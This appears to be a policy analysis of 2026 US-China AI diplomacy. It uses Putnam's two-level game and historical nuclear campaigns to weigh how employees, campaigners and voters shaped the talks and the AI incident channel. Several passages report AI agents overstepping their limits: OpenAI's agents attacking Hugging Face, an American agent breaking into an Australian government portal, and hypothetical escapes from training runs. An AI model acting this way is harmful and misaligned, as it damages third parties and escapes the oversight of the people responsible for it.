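### Two negotiations at once

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) describes international talks as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments and, at the same time, with legislators, ministries, interest groups and voters at home. A government's win-set is the range of deals it could get accepted at home. Acceptance may require a formal vote, such as the two-thirds majority a treaty needs in the US Senate, or just the cooperation of people who could block the deal in practice.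 Two governments can agree only on a deal that lies in both win-sets.

A larger win-set, the range of deals that would win approval at home, makes an agreement more likely but weakens the negotiator, because a rival who knows that a generous deal would pass will ask for one. A negotiator with a small win-set can truthfully say that the public would never accept further concessions. During talks on the Panama Canal, American officials repeatedly reminded Panama that at least 67 senators had to accept the treaty.

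Suppose governments A and B are discussing three possible deals to limit AI training. Deal 1 favours A, deal 2 favours neither and deal 3 favours B. Each government needs more than half of its public to support a deal. The table shows how many people in each country would accept each deal, before and after a campaign for restraint.

| Support at home | Deal 1 | Deal 2 | Deal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
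| A, before any campaign | 70% | 45% | 30% |
| A, after a mild campaign | 80% | 55% | 40% |
| A, after a strong campaign | 95% | 70% | 55% |
| B, before any campaign | 30% | 55% | 70% |
| B, after a strong campaign | 55% | 80% | 95% |

Before any campaign, A can accept only deal 1 and B only deals 2 and 3, so they reach no agreement. A mild campaign in A makes deal 2 possible. A strong one makes deal 3 possible as well, and B can hold out for it. Campaigning in A therefore makes an agreement easier to reach but may worsen its terms for A. If B's public becomes just as worried, all three deals are possible and neither government can use its voters as an excuse for rejecting one.

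A stricter approval rule can protect A. If A needed two-thirds support, the strong campaign would leave deal 2 as the only deal both could accept. But the same rule would prevent any agreement after the mild campaign.

Support for a deal also depends on what voters fear, and two voters who fear different things might both tell a pollster that they are worried about AI. Putnam notes that people who lose little when talks fail have less reason to accept a deal. A voter who expects uncontrolled AI to harm everyone has much to lose if talks fail, but one who mainly fears Chinese power may prefer no deal to an evenly balanced one.

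A divided public can make a deal easier. In one of Putnam's examples, 45% of people would accept only deal A, 45% only deal B, and 10% either, so both deals have 55% support. If instead 90% would accept only deal A, deal B is impossible. An AI agreement might similarly attract people who disagree about almost everything else, as the American campaigns of 2026 did.

A government may also sign in good faith and then fail to get the deal approved, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. A rival may not be able to distinguish this from cheating, especially since a government that has changed its mind can blame its legislature.

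### Employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called Pacing the Frontier. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of the signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. The total passed 1,300 within days.

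The open letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Their reason, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, is that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.

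Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. OpenAI also helped shape its wording, Axios reported, and Sam Altman said he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The letter is therefore weak evidence that employees forced their employers to change course, and better evidence that employees and executives wanted the same thing from Washington. In Putnam's terms, they were telling the government that part of the industry would accept an international deal, though companies can accept the tools for a slowdown more easily than the slowdown itself.

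### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was "acting responsibly". According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he suggested costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Both men said current models did not pose this threat.

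Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere. He left before he owned any of his Anthropic shares, so his warning cost him money and did not promote the company. His resignation is weaker evidence about how Anthropic behaved, because he had worked there for only four months. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

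### The Pro-Human coalition

In January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a hotel in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, had deliberately left out the AI industry, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*. The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. The declaration calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". It also covers child safety, monopolies, privacy and legal liability.

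The endorsers include Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Teachers' and actors' unions and evangelical leaders also signed. By September the declaration had more than a million signatures, Scripps News reported. A coalition this broad gives politicians of both parties some protection from criticism if they support the declaration, but its members may want very different things. A union that signed to protect jobs may have no view on whether Chinese inspectors should enter American data centres.

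Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were due to speak at the institute's assembly in Washington on 15 September. Coxon was to join them, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. In response to calls for a slowdown, House Speaker Mike Johnson had already said, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us", and Trump had called the industry's warnings exaggerated, according to NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026).

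### What the polls asked

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want AI to develop more carefully. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll on safety rules. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) tested the ideas in the institute's own declaration. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* presents polling on data centres.

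| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2025 | US adults | Should the government keep safety and data protection rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly"? | 80% yes |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters, online | Should superintelligence be prohibited until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it? | 69% agreed, 9% disagreed |
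| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | The same voters | A choice between human control with strong accountability, and fast progress without heavy rules | 80% to 10% |
| TPM's researchers, August 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Support or opposition to building data centres in their own community | 65% opposed |

The wording of the Future of Life Institute's poll questions favours its own position. The 80% result comes from a choice in which one option combined human control with protection for children, privacy and relationships, so it is unclear which part attracted people. The superintelligence question mentioned safety and public support but not the risk that China might continue developing it. The poll's margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 435 people, but a more precise poll is very unlikely to overturn a 60-point lead.

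Gallup's wording is more useful because it mentions a drawback. The polls suggest that American voters would tolerate slower development, but they do not show which international deals would win enough domestic support. None of the pollsters asked whether people would accept a particular agreement with China, foreign inspections, or an equal limit on both countries.

### AI in the November elections

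Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres and approved all but one, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The measures ranged from outright bans to advisory votes. More than half were in Ohio, so the results do not represent the country as a whole.

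Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Free Press Journal says the same 56% were referring to "AI and data centers", which is broader. Voters gave more weight to the economy, corruption and the state of democracy.

Opposition to a data centre is also a poor measure of fear about losing control of AI. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage when they explained their views, 15% mentioned their quality of life and 10% mentioned utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its makers. Opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology, but this does not show that the issue changed anyone's vote.

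*Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that several successful Democrats had campaigned against the industry and that some promised investigations after the election. Democratic control of Congress could make domestic rules easier to pass, but it would help less with a treaty, which 67 senators would still have to approve.

If the local votes slow the construction of data centres in the United States, Washington may become keener on a limit that also binds China, and Beijing could then demand more in return for agreeing. But developers may build elsewhere instead. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points to Google's announcement of a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

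### What the pressure changed

Campaigners can put an issue on the agenda without changing what companies do, and companies can change their policies without affecting what a government offers a rival. The evidence from 2026 is strongest for an effect on the agenda. By mid-September the Speaker of the House was answering questions about a moratorium, and lawmakers were urging him to pass safeguards. But the legislation due for a House vote that week dealt with how data centres affect electricity bills.

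The evidence that pressure changed company policy is weaker. Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned, but he gave other reasons for it, and OpenAI had already paused some training in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, also thought the attack had changed the companies' minds, even though he had reason to credit his own campaign instead.

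No public evidence shows that employees, campaigners or voters changed the American negotiating position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of guarding against shared risks a week after the midterms, but the two governments had agreed on an incident channel before the vote. In the days after the election, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that built data centres abroad, so he still seemed to want more computing power at home. Later records may reveal that private discussions had an effect, as they did for two earlier movements.

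### The campaign against fallout

On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive ash, and one of the crew later died. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Researchers in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth that year and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in them.

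The campaign affected government policy before there was a treaty. President Eisenhower told officials in 1958 that world opinion was obliging the United States to follow certain policies. Late that year, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Two months later, about 50,000 American women joined a protest called Women Strike for Peace.

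Campaigners also helped win approval at home. After negotiators agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, President Kennedy was unsure of winning the necessary two-thirds of the Senate, and he encouraged a citizens' committee to campaign for the treaty. He also won over the military chiefs by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests. Public pressure and this concession both helped the treaty pass the Senate, by 80 votes to 19.

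Nuclear fallout was an unusually good subject for a campaign because scientists could measure the harm in children's teeth, and governments could end most of it without giving up their weapons. The focus on fallout also limited what the campaign achieved, since much of the public lost interest once the tests moved underground. The campaign deserves only part of the credit for the test ban treaty, because the Cuban missile crisis also pushed leaders towards it.

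### The freeze and Reagan

In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn, ten states voted on a freeze and nine approved it, a result much like that of the data centre measures of 2026. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected the idea.

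President Reagan opposed the freeze, arguing that it would preserve Soviet advantages. Yet he opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, softened his language in January 1984 and signed the INF Treaty in 1987. Historians disagree about why. Lawrence Wittner gives much of the credit to the peace movement. Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, later said the White House had seen the freeze as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan changed course mainly because events in late 1983, including a NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow, made him fear an accidental war. Others credit the American arms build-up or the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

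Two episodes support a limited version of Wittner's view. In October 1983 Reagan added a proposal, known as build-down, for each side to retire more warheads than it added. He did so after members of Congress made their support for a new missile conditional on a more flexible position. This changed what the government offered abroad, although Soviet negotiators left the talks two months later.

In 1981 Reagan proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles, partly to calm protesters in Western Europe. Many officials expected Moscow to refuse. When Gorbachev accepted much the same proposal in 1987, Reagan could hardly withdraw it.

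But the movement did not get a freeze. NATO deployed its new missiles in 1983 despite the protests, and Reagan won 49 states the next year against an opponent who supported a freeze. The pressure seems to have made negotiation more attractive to Reagan, but not to have determined what he would sign. The fallout campaigners got much closer to what they wanted, partly because they asked less of governments.

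### Pressure on one side only

Both movements were much freer in the West. The Soviet Union had an official peace committee that criticised American weapons, but the authorities harassed and detained members of an independent group that formed in Moscow in 1982. Soviet leaders could therefore hope that Western protesters would stop NATO's missiles without any Soviet concession, so they had less reason to bargain until the missiles arrived.

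Beijing could make a similar calculation about American campaigners. In the example with three deals, B could hold out for its favourite deal when only A had a strong campaign. B could also refuse every deal if it expected voters in A to force a slowdown anyway. American campaigners could reduce this problem by demanding a limit that takes effect only if China accepts it too, but many of them want domestic rules whatever China does.

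Pressure within only one of the rival states can also help them agree. A mass movement is hard for a government to fake, so a visible one gives the other state some evidence that the concern is real. A US law that slowed American developers, backed by voters who would resist its repeal, would reassure Beijing more than a president's promise. It is harder for China to give Washington the same kind of evidence.

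Chinese law requires campaign groups to register with the authorities, and police supervise foreign non-profits. Employees of a Chinese developer would take a much greater risk than OpenAI's staff if they published a letter asking their government for a slowdown. The Chinese public may also have less desire for a slowdown. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, though the Chinese respondents were more urban and educated than the country's population as a whole.

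### Scientists and officials as another route

China has a win-set, the range of agreements that would gain approval at home, because Putnam's idea of approval does not require democracy. He notes that Japan's military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930. In China, the armed forces, the security services, and ministries and local governments that have invested in the industry could probably block or weaken an AI agreement. American negotiators would struggle to learn what these groups would accept, so Chinese officials could exaggerate the resistance at home to get better terms.

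Scientists may be able to persuade some of these people. Senior Chinese researchers already meet Western colleagues and officials through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In April 2025 Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, attended a study session on AI led by the computer scientist Zheng Nanning. Xi spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to warn of the risks early. Experts can therefore reach China's top leaders, but those leaders choose which experts they hear.

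Soviet history shows how much scientists' influence depends on whether the leader they advise wants an agreement. In July 1961 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged Nikita Khrushchev not to resume nuclear testing. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of colleagues, and the tests went ahead. In 1986 another physicist with similar access, Evgeny Velikhov, helped arrange for American scientists to set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. Mikhail Gorbachev had already stopped testing and wanted to show that a ban could be checked.

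## The talks between the United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping handled much of the 2026 diplomacy on AI themselves, at meetings in May, September and November. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, neither of which limits what either country may build.

### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023 the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global summit on AI safety, in Britain. With 26 other countries and the European Union, they recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named "unintended issues of control" as one source of risk. The signatories promised little beyond further discussion.

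American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted an emergency channel, the Chinese wanted to discuss export controls, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It probably required them to give up little, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision.

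### How the channel came about

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. The meeting produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing was trying to extend the two countries' trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit. *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (eNCA, 2026) reported that they discussed a channel for AI concerns. Bessent said he had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents, according to *미중, 정상회담 앞 무역·AI 의제 조율* (차, 2026). He also said the talks had resumed where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*),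 so the two teams may have begun discussing AI in May.

The United States therefore got roughly the same thing in 2026 that it had failed to get in 2024. China may have become more worried about AI, or it may have accepted an American request that was easy to grant in order to keep relations calm and avoid more export controls. China's consent to the channel is weak evidence of fear, because either motive would explain it.

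### Two texts and two names

Each government published its own account of what the leaders agreed in Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
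| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Which incidents count, and when the channel opens | Not stated | Not stated |

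The two accounts agree on the substance. They differ mainly over the name, which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

Washington uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, which matters little while both governments understand this. It could matter later, because researchers use the word for systems far beyond today's, and an official who took the American text literally could argue that no incident yet qualifies. A short list of examples in both languages would settle which incidents qualify better than a shared name would.

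AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. The list also records that the two militaries want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an AI system caused a clash between armed forces, officers might communicate under that memorandum instead of through the AI channel.

### What the channel would have to carry

Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel and what each side would tell the other. The attack on Hugging Face in July shows why both details matter. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI learned on 20 July, a week or more after the break-in, that its agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have warned Beijing before 20 July, but Beijing could have used the channel on 16 July to ask whether an American system was involved.

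The channel may therefore be more useful for asking questions than for giving warnings. To answer Beijing's questions quickly, Washington would need quick reports from US developers. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. A developer could comply with this law and still leave the federal government without the information it needs to answer Beijing.

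A warning may also expose secrets. To help the other side defend itself, a government might have to describe what the model can do and how it escaped, both of which an intelligence agency would want to know. The two governments could agree on a minimum notice that gives only the time, the systems under attack and the traces to look for. That would be enough for the other side to start defending itself, without revealing much about the model.

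### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. The second aim is separate from the first, because even two governments with no fear of losing control of AI would want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Bessent also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

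Six days later, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. There Xi called for AI to stay under human control and Trump opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Trump's objection to "globalist" rules does not rule out a deal with China alone, and he called for cooperation, according to the Chinese account of the meeting. But he had also said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A limit on the pace of development would be a brake even if only the two countries agreed to it. Xi had asked for shared rules and technical standards at a conference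 in Shanghai in July, so his stated position leaves more room for an international agreement than Trump's.

### What only one side has confirmed

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as calling this "very important". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that China's foreign ministry did not mention military limits in its account of the meeting. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's claim and Xinhua's more general wording.

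| Claim | Who made it | What the other side has published |
|---|---|---|
| Humans must take part in major military decisions that involve AI | Bessent | A general call to keep AI under human control |
| The two countries will use the name "super intelligence" | The White House | Respect for the American wording, but a text that uses "AI" |
| Officials will exchange methods for testing models | Bessent | An exchange of views on risks and benefits |
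| The two countries should learn from each other in AI, not guard against each other | Xi | Nothing similar in the White House text |
| Trump called in Shenzhen for cooperation on AI | China's foreign ministry | No American account of the talks by the day after the meeting |

Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports Xi's September remark about learning from each other. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that an American account was missing.

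Beijing's silence may mean that it accepts Bessent's version but prefers not to discuss its weapons in public. But both governments published the nuclear commitment in 2024, and Beijing has not published this broader one. If Chinese commanders later let an AI system choose targets, Beijing could truthfully say it had never publicly promised not to.

Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would have to decide which operations are major and how much a human must do. If drones carry out 200 strikes in one operation, a commander might approve the operation once or each strike separately, and either could count as human involvement. Even a strict version would cover only weapons, not an agent that escapes from a company's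 training run.

### The chip rule of 16 November

The Commerce Department's interim rule restricts remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. It is meant to stop Chinese developers that cannot buy the best chips from renting time on them in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter.

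The dispute is an obstacle because Chinese officials have long suspected that the United States talks about safety in order to hold China back, and a new restriction three days before a summit gives them more reason to think so. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks for the United States, helped draft the restriction. The restriction could also make a future agreement harder to check, because Chinese developers who lose access to rented American chips may switch to chips made in China, which American and Taiwanese sales records do not cover.

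The talks continued despite the dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in the Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times that Trump was Xi's "best option" for stopping further controls. If she is right, pressure over chips gave Beijing a reason to keep talking.

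The United States could also trade access to better chips for Chinese restraint on AI. Suppose, using invented values, that Washington gains 7 from Chinese restraint and Beijing loses 6, while Beijing gains 10 from access to the chips and Washington loses 5. The trade would leave Washington 2 better off and Beijing 4 better off. If Chinese chips improved until foreign access was worth only 5 to Beijing, it would lose 1 by the trade and refuse. The offer therefore has to be something Beijing still wants enough to accept restraint in return.

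Bessent said China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, because it was building its own supply. This suggests that offering China more H200s would no longer secure much restraint. Beijing's objection to the November rule suggests that it values rented access to better chips more, though it may also have objected to avoid setting a precedent.

China can also restrict exports. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. These minerals go into chips, weapons and other products, so Beijing could respond to a restriction on computing by withholding the minerals. Such exchanges would more easily produce a trade truce than a limit on AI.

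So far chips have been an obstacle and a possible bargaining asset, but neither government has publicly offered to trade them for AI restraint. Bessent treated the subjects separately, saying that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American developers must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls, said William Yang of the International Crisis Group. That may soon make it harder for a president to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint.

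### What other states want

The leaders of Norway and Finland, Jonas Gahr Støre and Alexander Stubb, started a joint statement on frontier AI that 22 leaders had signed by 22 September. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* names the prime ministers of Singapore, Canada and Australia among the signatories, but not Trump or Xi. The statement remained open for others to sign.

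The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. According to CNA, they also want UN members to consider creating a global body that would write standards for frontier AI, help states check compliance, and call governments together when models reach certain levels of ability.

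The request to share incident reports goes further than the US-China channel in one respect, because it would inform any country at risk of attack by an escaped system. Australia learned this year that an American AI agent had entered one of its government portals, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned it. The proposed institution would go much further because it would include verification, which neither the dialogue nor the channel does. But the signatories asked states only to explore creating it.

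The UN was already discussing the danger when the statement appeared. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, describes the events in New York. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", French President Emmanuel Macron and Stubb pressed for stronger controls, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

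The United States and China have cooperated at the UN before. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI, and each country co-sponsored the other's. Neither resolution was binding. The Security Council can impose obligations, but either country can veto them.

Smaller states also have some power. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, urged every country to bar from its market any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A developer would lose little by leaving one small market, but it would lose more by leaving a group of 22 countries that includes Canada and Australia. Those countries would all have to adopt the same requirements, and their statement does not commit them to do so.

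Britain is planning another attempt through the G20, a group of major economies whose presidency it takes over from the United States in December. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree on an AI safety "pact" in Manchester in November 2027, according to a Politico report summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. One person familiar with the plan described it as almost a "coalition of the willing". The pact would still need American and Chinese approval, and Britain will probably begin with private talks instead of a public proposal.

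### The talks against the five conditions

| Condition | What favours an agreement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared belief | Both governments speak of keeping AI under human control | An agreed meaning of losing control |
| Incentive | Each gains from an early warning about the other's accident | A reason for either to give up speed |
| Verification | Either side can test whether the line works | Any way to check that the other reports its incidents |
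| Enforcement | A government caught hiding an incident may lose the other's help | Any stated penalty |
| Domestic support | Trump kept the talks going after his party's midterm losses | Support for a limit on development, or for easing chip controls |

The two governments' shared belief in the danger is weaker than their leaders' words suggest. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI earlier in September as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media had treated similar warnings as a plan to hold China back. By the end of the month both governments had softened their language, but neither had described a way it thought its own developers might lose control of AI.

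The United States and China have enough incentive to open a channel of communication, because neither gives up much by doing so, but they have much less incentive to slow AI development. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* describes Washington as focused on keeping its lead and Beijing as publicly emphasising oversight, though a government that is behind has less to lose by asking the one ahead to be careful.

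A channel that two governments use repeatedly provides some verification and enforcement. Suppose Beijing had a one-in-five chance of discovering each incident that Washington hid. If Washington hid five, the chance that Beijing would discover at least one would be 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Washington might then report most incidents for fear of losing Beijing's warnings. That fear would not be enough to enforce a limit on training, because one undiscovered breach could decide the race.

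The present measures have enough American support. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the midterm results had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Trump did not need the Senate's approval for the channel, though he would need it for a treaty. There is much less evidence about what China's ministries and armed forces would accept.

By early December 2026, the two countries had clearly completed only the first of the four steps to success, opening talks. They had partly completed the second. They had agreed in writing on a dialogue and a channel, but they published separate texts and left out the details needed to use the channel. The military understanding was less advanced, because only one side had described it.

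It is too early to judge the third step, compliance. Neither September text gave an opening date for the channel, so the governments have not broken a promise by not having opened it. The dialogue did have a deadline, which the governments met if the Shenzhen summit itself counts as the November exchange, as The Korea Times had anticipated. The accounts of the summit do not describe a separate meeting of AI specialists.

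Nothing agreed in these talks has yet reduced the danger of losing control of AI. A working communication channel might help a country contain an escaped system faster and avoid blaming its rival, but it would not make either country's developers less likely to lose control.

### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reported that some analysts thought the AI dialogue would matter more in the long run than the trade truce. Small agreements can build trust because they let each side watch the other keep a promise when little is at stake. They also make officials settle practical questions that a larger agreement would have to answer, such as what counts as an incident. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group similarly expected the two sides to start with farm trade because it was relatively easy.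 The 1963 hotline agreement came less than seven weeks before the test ban, although the Cuban crisis prompted both.

Small agreements can also take the place of larger ones. A leader can point to a channel for talks as evidence to worried voters that something is being done, and officials can spend a year on procedures while developers train new models. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said summit diplomacy was unlikely to bring substantive change to the relationship. The week of the September summit fits this view, since Trump accepted a dialogue with China and rejected any international scheme within the same few days.

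A channel can only displace a larger agreement that had some chance of happening. Suppose the chance of a limit on training within two years is 4%. If the channel halves that chance, it falls by 2 percentage points, a loss that avoiding a single misunderstanding might outweigh. But if a severe accident raised the chance to 40%, and the two governments then settled for a faster hotline that halved it, the chance would fall by 20 points. The risk that a channel displaces a stronger agreement is therefore low now and would be highest just after the kind of shock that might make such an agreement possible.

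Trump and Xi's next chance to go further is the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump said that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). They still have to settle the tariff cuts and the trade truce, which runs out on 10 January, so AI may get little time. Sources told Patrick (*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026) that Washington had stripped down the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a setting for the two leaders to meet. An opening date for the channel, a named office on each side and a list of incidents to report would be modest results, but better evidence of progress than another promise to talk.
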